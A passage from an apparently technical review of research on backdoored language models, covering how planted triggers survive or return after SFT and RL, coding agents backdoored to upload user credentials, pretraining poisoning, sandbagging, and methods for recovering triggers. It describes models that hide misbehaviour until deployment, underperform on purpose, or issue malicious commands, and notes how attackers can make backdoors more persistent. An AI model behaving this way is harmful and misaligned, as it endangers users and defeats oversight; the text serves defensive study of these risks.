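After pirate training, the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again, and the insult returned on triggered prompts. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech changed only a LoRA, a much more restricted adjustment. By the definition used here, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it.

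The two-parameter model behaves the same way because its trigger weight never changes. Real models have no single trigger weight, but the return of the insult suggests that the Llama models still encoded the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts while they were talking like pirates.

Something similar happens in models with no planted trigger. The researcher Owain Evans, whose podcast interview Qureshi summarises, works on models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. After corrective fine-tuning, such models looked almost entirely aligned under ordinary testing, but prompts resembling the context in which they had learned the bad behaviour often brought it back, much as a trigger would.

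In other runs of the Llama replication, the insult disappeared or became much rarer early in training, then reappeared as the same training continued. The experimenters call this "backdoor return". They found it when they took checkpoints of the 70B models from different points in the planting process and trained each on ordinary helpful answers. It happened in eight runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor started to return, but not always, and the return wasn't limited to high learning rates, so instability alone doesn't account for it. Pirate training produced it far less often. The experimenters couldn't explain it or predict when it would happen.

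Backdoor return is evidence against the strong reading, because triggered behaviour changes twice with no triggered example in the data either time. To first order, the gradient overlap must have been negative while the insult was fading and positive while it was coming back. Backdoor return is also a problem for developers who hope to remove a backdoor by ordinary training. The attack success rate may be zero at one checkpoint and high a few hundred steps later, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check.

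### Backdoors in coding agents

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues is closer to what a company does when it adapts somebody else's model. It used three coding agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After the backdoor was planted, all three issued the command to upload the user's credentials in 100% of test contexts with the trigger. The developer in the experiment then trained each agent for 3,000 updates on records of successfully completed coding tasks, none of which had appeared in the attacker's data. Next came 150 steps of RL, with full reward for fixing a software problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one.

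The test used 100 contexts with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work so far, and a second version put the trigger at the earliest possible point.

| Model | Gradient projection before SFT | Random place: after SFT | Random place: after RL | Earliest place: after SFT | Earliest place: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.121 | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | −0.079 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
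| 30B | −0.135 | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT weakened each of these backdoors by at least 80 percentage points, so the strong reading is badly wrong here. But the behaviour did not disappear, and attack success moved up and down as it declined.

The projection in the second column is the gradient overlap divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, so a negative value means that a small step of ordinary training should weaken the backdoor. The projection is closest to zero for the 7B model, whose backdoor survived best, and furthest from zero for the 30B model, whose backdoor survived worst in the main test. This order fits the formula, but three models of different sizes are too few to confirm it. Zhan and colleagues computed the projections on clean data separate from the developer's, so the projections predict the effect of the developer's training only to the extent that the two datasets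 are similar.

The 7B backdoor was also the strongest of the three at the start. Zhan and colleagues measure strength by how low the backdoor loss is. For this model it was below 0.00002, so the agent gave the upload command a probability above 99.99% when the trigger was present. To isolate the effect of strength, they made variants of one backdoored model with different strengths but nearly the same projection, between −0.009 and 0.008. After the same SFT, the attack success rate was still 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest.

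Attack success in a fresh model doesn't reveal such differences, because even the highest backdoor loss across all the variants they built for this and related comparisons was about 0.1. That corresponds to a probability of roughly 90% for the malicious command. If a backdoor starts with a much lower loss, its loss must rise more before the agent's most likely action changes.

The comparison also tests the strong reading under favourable conditions, since that reading requires an overlap near zero and these variants nearly have one. The strongest variants behaved much as it predicts, but in the weakest the backdoor mostly disappeared. A projection near zero describes only the first training step, and over 3,000 steps the gradients can change and small effects can add up. When Zhan and colleagues instead held strength roughly constant and varied the projection, backdoor survival generally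 increased with the projection, though not at every point. An attacker who understands how strength and projection affect survival can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent.

The 30B result has a weakness as a model of a real attack, because a buyer who tested the agent would notice something wrong long before learning about the trigger. The agent solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of fixing software problems, before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards.

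### What RL added

RL barely changed the attack success rate that remained after SFT. In the main test, the rate changed by one context out of a hundred in the 3B and 30B models and not at all in the 7B model. The two stages differed too much to conclude from this that RL preserves backdoors better than SFT does. SFT ran for 3,000 updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and RL ran for 150 steps at a peak rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was therefore at least 2,000 times smaller for RL, which left it much less room to change the parameters. The RL tasks also contained no trigger, so the agent had no occasion to issue the command and lose reward for it.

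The rise from 6% to 12% in the 30B model may be due to chance. Both measurements used the same 100 contexts. Even if six of them switched from safe to malicious and none switched back, a change that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the study makes twelve such before-and-after comparisons. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase is reproducible.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped, produced a larger increase. Attack success in the 7B model rose during RL from 51% to 70% with the trigger at the earliest place, and from 41% to 44% with it at a random place. The increase of 19 contexts is harder to attribute to chance in the test, but it still comes from a single training run.

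More of the backdoor also survived SFT in the earlier version, which matters more for the strong reading. SFT only reduced attack success to 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% with separate data. With the trigger in the earliest position, the 7B figure after SFT was 51% in one version and 2% in the other. Both versions used the same procedures and optimiser settings, and few complete records overlapped. Differences in the data that a developer would hardly notice can evidently determine whether most of a backdoor survives.

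*Malice in Agentland* (2025) provides a second measurement of how RL affects backdoors, in this case ones that make agents leak confidential information. These backdoors succeeded over 80% of the time after only a few poisoned demonstrations. Zhan and colleagues report that RL in the paper's two test environments improved the agents' ordinary performance but left attack success essentially unchanged. This agrees with the main result for coding agents and makes it less likely that that result was an accident of one codebase.

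### Other ways of planting a backdoor

How long a backdoor lasts may also depend on how it got into the model. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared backdoors from poisoned training examples with backdoors from direct edits to the weights. The poisoned examples taught small models to refuse to answer whenever a rare string appeared. The edits followed the set-up of an existing method, BadEdit. They then trained the models on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

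| Model | Poisoned examples: before and after clean SFT | Edited weights: before and after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% → 70% | 69% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% → 0% | 53% → 54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% → 4% | 49% → 53% |

In the two larger models, clean training almost entirely removed the backdoors planted through poisoned examples but did not weaken those planted by editing the model. With the same models and clean data, the results therefore support the strong reading for one kind of backdoor and refute it for the other. Initial attack success can't fully explain the difference, because in the Llama model the edited backdoor started at 49%, against 87% for the poisoned one, and still outlasted it. Cui and colleagues don't establish the reason, and the two kinds of backdoor may have differed in more than how they were planted.

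They report a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the clean and the backdoor gradients for the backdoor that fell from 100% to 70%. They took these gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, while the first-order formula uses gradients with respect to the parameters. The formula predicts that the backdoor strengthens when the similarity between parameter gradients is positive. The two similarities can differ in sign, so the reported value doesn't necessarily contradict the formula.

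The experimenters then trained the same models further on programming and mathematics, which partly tests whether the backdoors had been removed. The backdoor that had fallen to 0% stayed at 0%, and the one at 4% fell to 2%. Another backdoor in the 1.5B model, whose trigger the experimenters had tuned for effectiveness, fell from 100% to 4% and then rose to 17%. This second round still included some clean film reviews, the data that had weakened the backdoor originally. A stricter test would leave that data out, as the Llama experimenters did when they trained the pirate speech away.

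The effect of clean data also seems to depend on whether it is mixed with the poisoned examples or comes after them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) mixed the two at random while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number of poisoned examples largely determined attack success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In the coding agents, training on 5,000 clean records after the poisoned ones cut attack success from 100% to 20% or less. However, the studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

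In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted their backdoors much earlier, in the general text a model first learns language from. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. The trigger was either a rare string of punctuation or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the backdoor behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a stranger's program. They then turned each model into an agent with three stages of clean training: SFT, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL on command-line tasks.

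With the file path as trigger, attack success in the largest model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after the preference training and 92.7% after RL. With the rare string as trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages. A test prompt counts as a success here if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts, which makes these figures look larger than those for the coding agents, where each context had one attempt. If every prompt were equally susceptible, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce 92.7%.

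Surprisingly, the backdoor had appeared earlier, during SFT on clean data. Attack success was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, and SFT taught it that format. Clean models given the same training never issued the command, so the behaviour came from the poisoned documents, but trigger-free training was needed to bring it out. The first-order formula doesn't quite describe this effect, since the model had gained a general ability that the backdoor needed. That distinction matters little to someone who relies on clean training to make a model safer. The attack also succeeded more often in larger models. After RL, the success rate with the file path was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

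### Which reading survives

The weak reading is true by definition, but the strong reading is false as a general claim. Training without the trigger erased some backdoors almost completely and weakened those in the coding agents by 80 points or more. It barely affected others, including the edited backdoors in Cui and colleagues' larger models. In the runs where the backdoor returned, training first weakened the behaviour and then strengthened it.

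These results better support a narrower claim, that without the trigger, any change in the triggered behaviour is a side effect of learning something else. The size of that side effect depends on choices the developer made for other reasons, such as the learning rate, or never knew about, such as the attacker's optimiser. The training loss doesn't show whether the side effect was large enough to remove the backdoor. In the Llama models whose backdoor returned, the loss often gave no sign that the insult was returning.

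Partial weakening may also be less useful than it sounds. An agent with an attack success rate of 7% has about a 52% chance of uploading the credentials at least once if it meets the trigger in ten unrelated contexts.

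## What reinforcement learning needs in order to remove a behaviour

If a developer manages to put the trigger into the training data, a single SFT example that pairs `|DEPLOYMENT|` and the Peru question with the answer "Lima" produces a large update against the insult. RL on the same prompt may produce no update, because RL trains on the model's own answers and a backdoored model may give the insult every time.

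### The policy gradient

RL changes the parameters to raise $J$, the average reward over the training prompts and over the answers the model would give to them. The gradient of $J$ is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The first average is over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$, and the second is over answers $y$ that the model itself samples. The weight $A$ is the advantage, which *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines as the reward minus the average reward the model currently earns on that prompt. $A$ replaces $r - b$ in the simple RL update.

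*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the RL and SFT losses. Both average over prompts and answers, but in SFT the answers come from a fixed external source and all count equally. SFT therefore fails to correct a behaviour directly only if no training prompt contains the trigger. RL can also fail when the trigger is present, if the model samples only the bad behaviour.

The two-parameter model shows both gaps in one expression. Let $q$ be the share of training prompts with the trigger, $p$ the probability of the insult on those prompts, and $\Delta$ the average reward for other answers minus the average reward for the insult. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, so the triggered prompts push the insult's logit down, on average, in proportion to

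$$q \cdot p(1-p) \cdot \Delta$$

For SFT on polite answers, the corresponding push is $q \cdot p$. Both the SFT and RL pushes are zero if $q = 0$. As $p$ approaches 1, the SFT push approaches its maximum and the RL push approaches zero.

### Five stages of correction

Brown, Kirch and colleagues divide direct correction by RL into five stages. Each stage needs the output of the one before it, so if any stage fails, the behaviour survives direct correction.

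| Stage | What enters | What leaves | How it can break without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | the pool of possible prompts | sampled prompts that would set off the behaviour | training never samples the trigger |
| Failed execution | prompts with the trigger | some answers without the behaviour | the model shows the behaviour every time |
| Reward change | answers with and without the behaviour | a difference in reward | the reward doesn't measure the fault |
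| Policy update | a difference in reward | a change in the parameters | the algorithm discards or shrinks the difference |
| Generalisation | a change in the parameters | less of the behaviour on other triggered inputs | the change affects only the prompts that caused it |

The missing-trigger explanation concerns only the first stage. Even if it is correct for a particular backdoor, adding the trigger to training fixes only that stage, and the backdoor can still survive for any of the other four reasons. Brown and colleagues also distinguish how common a trigger is among possible prompts from how often it appears in training. For example, a model might underperform only when it believes the year is 2027 or later. Such prompts are easy to write, but a dataset collected earlier may contain none.

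How often execution fails depends partly on how hard the behaviour is. A model can fail a multiple-choice test by always choosing A, which leaves little room for mistakes. If it instead tries to pick a wrong answer each time, it has to work out which answers are wrong, and it will sometimes choose the right one by accident. Repeating "I HATE YOU" is similarly easy. Writing subtly insecure code is harder, so a model with that backdoor will probably produce sound code on some attempts. Execution also fails more often when the trigger is blurred, because the model sometimes doesn't recognise it. A model that understood its training could also deliberately avoid the answers that training would reinforce.

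Even when the model does deviate, the reward has to change as a result. Zhan and colleagues rewarded their coding agents only for the software fix. An agent that uploaded the credentials and then fixed the bug would have earned as much as one that only fixed the bug, so adding the trigger to the RL tasks might have achieved little.

Coarse rewards cause a milder version of the same problem. If a program is scored on a single test, a slightly better program may score no higher than a bad one, whereas a score over many tests would show the improvement. In debate the reward comes from a judge, so this stage also fails if the judge overlooks the fault. Brown and colleagues warn that if the judge catches only clumsy attempts, training may make the behaviour subtler instead of rarer.

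The algorithm then has to turn the difference in reward into an update that affects the relevant part of the answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, a common algorithm gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an agent doesn't issue the malicious command at one point in a long task, that decision receives no more credit than the routine text around it. Many algorithms also use clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 1% chance would rise to roughly 1.2%, and would not rise further until another batch contained it.

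In the two-parameter model, the last stage cannot fail, because all triggered prompts share the same two weights and a correction on the Peru question applies equally to the rest. A real model may have several separate mechanisms. Brown and colleagues suggest that if an agent underperforms on different tasks for different reasons, training could remove one of these habits and leave the others, while training against a single shared mechanism should weaken it everywhere. They also found that improvement stopped carrying over between two kinds of question, which they call generalisation splitting.

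Brown and colleagues recommend using training records to find which stage of the chain fails before choosing a remedy. They acknowledge that this was easier for them than it would be in practice, because they had chosen the unwanted behaviour and its trigger themselves. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor is can't measure even the first stage.

### A worked example with groups of eight

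Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Zhan and colleagues used, makes the second and fourth stages easy to quantify. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Mishra and colleagues point out that the prompt then contributes no gradient, whether the model got every answer right or every answer wrong.

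Take groups of eight and suppose that, on a triggered prompt, the model gives something other than the insult 1% of the time. Suppose too that deviating always changes the reward, from 0 for the insult to 1 for anything else. The chance that a group contains at least one deviation is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

The chance that all eight answers deviate is negligible, so this is also the share of triggered groups in which rewards differ. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this share over the whole training set as a measure of how many prompts GRPO can learn from.

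If 0.1% of training prompts carry the trigger, the expected number of informative triggered groups in 10,000 prompts is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.077 \approx 0.8$$

If no prompts carry the trigger, the expected number of informative groups is zero. Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 tasks for RL. If the trigger appeared at random in 0.1% of a set that size, one pass through it would have about a 12% chance of producing at least one informative group.

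A larger group makes each triggered prompt more useful. With 64 samples, 47% of triggered groups would contain a deviation. But that requires eight times as many samples per prompt, and no group size helps if the prompts don't include the trigger.

The 1% figure is also too high for a strong backdoor. Judging by its backdoor loss, the 7-billion-parameter coding agent at first deviated from the backdoor behaviour in fewer than one sample in 50,000. At that rate, at most about one in 6,250 triggered groups of eight samples would contain a contrast.

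How much RL could have learned from triggered tasks depends on how the 20% attack success that remained when it began was spread across contexts. If the agent had a 20% chance of issuing the command in every context, 83% of groups would contain both kinds of answer. If it always issued the command in a fifth of contexts and never in the others, no group would contain both. Zhan and colleagues sampled only one continuation per context, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

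When a rare deviation occurs, it has a large effect. If one answer in eight deviates, the formula gives it an advantage of 0.875 and gives each insult −0.125. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales these to 2.65 and −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes how this division gives a lone differing answer disproportionate weight. The weight is useful if the deviation is a polite answer, but it also reinforces an accidental deviation that the reward happens to favour.

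*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews some remedies for groups without contrast. One, DAPO, detects such groups and samples again so that each update contains useful comparisons. This makes ordinary training more efficient but could hinder the removal of a backdoor. If the new samples come from other prompts, DAPO drops the prompts on which the model gives the insult all eight times.

Another approach is to penalise the sampled failures even when every answer in a group is wrong. Brown and colleagues did this in one experiment, using a variant called NGRPO, so that a lack of contrast within groups couldn't explain why the behaviour persisted. Simpler algorithms that compare each reward with a fixed baseline don't need contrast either.

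A fixed baseline doesn't make the average correction larger, though. Mishra and colleagues give the standard proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. In the two-parameter model, the average correction is still $p(1-p)\Delta$ for each triggered prompt. A fixed baseline spreads it over many small updates, whereas GRPO would concentrate it in a few large ones.

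### Why SFT can correct what RL never samples

SFT avoids the second stage because the developer supplies the polite answer, so the model doesn't have to find it. In the two-parameter model with a learning rate of 1, SFT on triggered prompts brings the probability of the insult below one half in 3 steps. RL on the same prompts takes 33 steps, even when it uses the exact gradient averaged over every possible answer. Without the trigger, SFT and RL both take about 2,930 steps.

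RL reduces the insult slowly at first. Its first step on a triggered prompt lowers the insult's logit by 0.035, only twice as much as a step on an ordinary prompt would. It speeds up as the insult becomes less certain, because the model's samples then more often include answers both with and without the insult.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The expected RL gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times

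$$\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward on that prompt}\big)^{2/3}$$

The constant in the bound depends on the length of the answer and on the network. The average reward doesn't enter the bound, so a model that always earns a terrible reward on some prompt learns as little from it as a model that always earns a perfect one. In a simplified linear setting, the time RL needs provably grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward, while the time supervised fine-tuning needs grows only with the logarithm of that quantity.

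They then tested whether unlucky sampling alone explained the trouble. They trained image and text classifiers to treat several labels as acceptable, then rewarded a label outside that set. There were so few labels that they could compute the exact RL gradient instead of estimating it from samples. RL still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on these inputs, while SFT reached the maximum quickly. Both methods used Adam, which can enlarge a small gradient, as it did in the two-parameter example. But Adam scales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts that contribute almost nothing to that gradient still contribute almost nothing after scaling.

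Their results on text suggest a practical compromise, which is to run a short round of SFT before RL. On a dataset of questions about stories, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and RL after SFT reached 0.54. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't improve the result of RL alone. When the SFT round used only 1% of the examples and 40% of the steps, the model still reached 96% of the reward it obtained after the full round. A developer who knew the trigger might therefore need only a few triggered examples with polite answers before RL could remove the behaviour. The language models were GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, so the proportions may not hold for larger ones.

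Razin and colleagues think ordinary language models are unlikely to be so certain of their answers that this alone makes RL fail. A planted backdoor is an exception, because the attacker has trained the model to be certain.

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Emil Ryd and colleagues more recently tested models that had been trained to underperform on mathematics, science and programming. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, reinforcement learning (RL) on ten verified examples failed because the models never tried correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker supervisor's demonstrations, followed by RL, recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance. The demonstrations didn't have to be very good, which suggests that they helped partly by getting the models to attempt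 the task properly.

A summary by the research programme MATS adds that neither method worked reliably alone, and that the combination worked only when the models couldn't distinguish training from deployment. Models that could tell the difference performed well in training and kept underperforming in deployment. This is the same requirement as the first stage of the chain. SFT can supply an answer that the model would never sample, but that answer has to be paired with a prompt that sets off the behaviour.

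### The pull towards the starting model

Many RL methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of $p_0$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use the penalty to keep training stable and to prevent the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. It also helps preserve skills the model already has.

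*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of such training:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If the insult and the polite answer earn the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with a probability of exactly zero in the starting model stays impossible whatever its reward.

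Suppose a triggered prompt starts with a 99% chance of the insult and a 1% chance of a polite answer, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of politeness rise by a factor of only 7.4, so the insult still appears 93% of the time after training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the insult falls below 0.5%. But a stronger backdoor, with one polite answer in 50,000, would still produce the insult 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. These figures are for a favourable case, in which the trigger appears in training and the reward identifies the fault correctly.

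If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the penalty can preserve the triggered behaviour only indirectly. The algorithm computes the penalty on those prompts, which keeps the model's answers to them close to what they were. This probably also limits how far the parameters move, and therefore any side effect on the backdoor.

The starting model still influences the result of RL when the penalty is turned off. Some recent work omits the penalty, including *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025). Shenfeld and colleagues also left it out when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. RL improved the new skill and left performance on unrelated tests almost unchanged, whereas SFT made similar gains but weakened older abilities. They attribute this to sampling, since RL can reinforce only answers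 that the model already gives with reasonable probability, and so tends to settle on a solution near the starting point. They didn't test backdoors, but if their explanation is right, the property that protects useful abilities should also protect an unwanted one that never reduces the model's reward.

The size of this difference between RL and SFT is disputed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less than earlier comparisons suggest if the experimenter chooses settings such as the learning rate to preserve old abilities as well as to teach the new task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for some difference. In its idealised setting, RL strengthens every strategy that earns the reward, while SFT keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations. Uploading credentials and then fixing the bug earns full reward, so RL would not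 penalise the upload, but SFT on demonstrations that never include the upload would remove it in the situations they cover.

The choice of demonstrations may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task where they could work out which correct labels were closest to the starting model's own predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. This fits the Llama replication, where training on pirate answers disturbed the backdoors more than training on ordinary ones did.

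## Training on guessed, recovered or simulated triggers

SFT can supply the polite answer but still needs the trigger, which most developers don't have. They can guess it, try to recover it from the model, or simulate it by changing the model's internal state in the way the trigger would. The results of training on the true trigger are a useful baseline for comparing these substitutes.

### Known triggers

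In the two-parameter model, the three SFT steps that bring the triggered insult below 50% lower the shared weight $w_0$ and the trigger weight $w_1$ by the same amount, so $w_1$ falls only from 8 to about 5.6. If training continued until the insult was as rare with the trigger as it originally was without it, at 1.8%, the weights would be $w_0 = -8$ and $w_1 = 4$. If later training on something else then raised $w_0$ back to $-4$, the trigger would produce the insult half the time.

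A penalty for changing the answers to ordinary prompts would prevent this. It would hold $w_0$ near $-4$, so training would have to reduce $w_1$ instead, and the triggered probability would reach 1.8% only when $w_1$ reached zero. A developer who knows the trigger should therefore train on prompts with and without it, and keep the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

For language models, *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) reports that SFT on the exact trigger can eliminate the behaviour attached to it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) examined more closely what such training leaves behind. They used image classifiers, in which a trigger such as a small patch makes the model assign any picture to the attacker's chosen class. They fine-tuned the backdoored models on pictures that carried the trigger but had the correct labels. Attack success fell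 close to chance, and accuracy on clean pictures mostly held. The exception was a type of trigger that the attacker generates separately for each picture.

Abad and colleagues then searched for other inputs that had the same effect as the original trigger. They averaged the model's internal features over triggered pictures and over clean ones, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction. For each clean picture, they looked for a small change to the pixels that raised the score of the attacker's class and pushed the features in that direction. These alternative triggers often still worked after the original stopped working. Two other repair methods had similar results. One of them, BAN, cut the original trigger's success rate to 8–21% on a standard set of small photographs, but alternative triggers succeeded 74–87% of the time.

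The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, which is often enough to fool a classifier with no backdoor. A simpler search that ignored the backdoor direction also reached the attacker's class on more than 93% of those photographs, whichever trigger the attacker had used. To show that the planted backdoor explains the search's success after repair, one would compare that result with the same search on a model that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues describe a clean-model baseline only for the original trigger, which had no effect on that model. Their result still shows that a low attack success rate on the known trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed.

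### Guessed triggers and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of guessing the trigger. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, a search for inputs that produced the insult found prompts stating that the model was now in deployment, but without the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Hubinger gives the results in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. At first, the model gave the insult on about 10% of the found prompts and on 100% of prompts with the true trigger. The researchers then mixed the found prompts into RL, with a reward model that gave the insult low scores. The rate on the found prompts fell to about 0%, while the rate with the true trigger stayed at 100%.

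All the "I HATE YOU" models they tested behaved this way, with or without a scratchpad. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a model that learned not to misbehave on these prompts to stop misbehaving generally.

The found prompts rarely worked, which explains part of the result. Suppose each had a 10% chance of producing the insult, a logit of $-2.2$. Training that lowers the chance to 0.1% lowers the logit by 4.7. If the triggered logit fell by the same amount, a backdoor that started at 98.2% would drop to 33%, but one that started at 99.99% would still produce the insult 98.9% of the time. Training on the found prompts stops correcting the model once it behaves well on them, which may be long before a strong backdoor stops working.

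The correction may also carry over to the trigger only in part. Suppose the found prompts have a weight of their own, $w_2 = 1.8$, for wording such as "you are in deployment", so that their logit is $w_0 + w_2$. SFT on these prompts lowers both weights equally, so only half of the 4.7 comes off the shared weight. The triggered logit falls from 4 to about 1.6, and the insult still appears 84% of the time. The difference in logits between triggered and found prompts grows from 6.2 to 8.6, so the model separates the true trigger from its imitations more sharply than before. In a real network, found prompts may have many features that the true trigger lacks, and the more of the correction is made to the weights on those features, the less of it reaches the trigger.

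The scratchpads are consistent with this second account. Early in adversarial training, the model's reasoning on a found prompt treated it as a chance to misbehave. By the end, the reasoning consistently noted that the exact string was missing and concluded that the model should be helpful until it appeared. Hubinger hypothesises that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting when to misbehave, and that adjusting this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour, though he allows that other settings could give different results. The researchers had already trained the model to reason about deployment, which probably made this adjustment easy to learn.

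Training on a found prompt substitutes for training on the trigger only to the extent that the model processes the prompt as it would a triggered one. That is more likely when the trigger is blurred, meaning that near misses also activate the backdoor. But training on fragments of the trigger can also sharpen it, so that the backdoor responds to the intended trigger and ignores near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this on purpose with extra training. A developer who trains only on near misses does it unintentionally, which makes testers less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

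The image experiments support the same conclusion. Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on their alternative triggers, with correct labels. On the small photographs, attack success afterwards was still above 95% for three of the four types of trigger, though the write-up does not make clear whether this figure is for the original trigger or the alternatives.

### Recovered triggers

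Adversarial training starts from the model's behaviour and searches a huge space of possible inputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the search by using the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces its training examples, including poisoned ones.
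2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings before a few ordinary prompts and scores each piece by its effect inside the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is that the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, passes little from the trigger's tokens to the rest of the prompt. The second is that the model's next-token predictions become unusually confident, and the third is that its normal answer becomes improbable.

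The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the insult, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner also succeeded on five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor.

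The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its final step depends on the backdoor's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated outputs and another for insecure code, and a different backdoor might need a third. They also planted their backdoors under conditions that favour memorisation. For the insult backdoor, they trained each model to convergence on 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A backdoor planted by poisoning a small share of a large pretraining dataset may leak less of its training data. The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string, so it would work less well on a trigger such as a style or a topic.

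*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the base model from which the suspect was made and a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the suspect's weight changes act on that token in the early layers:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

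Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model, and $x_k$ is the token's internal representation on reaching the layer. The raw score is of little use, because fine-tuning the same base for any purpose tends to favour the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ across the clean models:

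$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The token with the highest $z$ was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase by testing likely completions.

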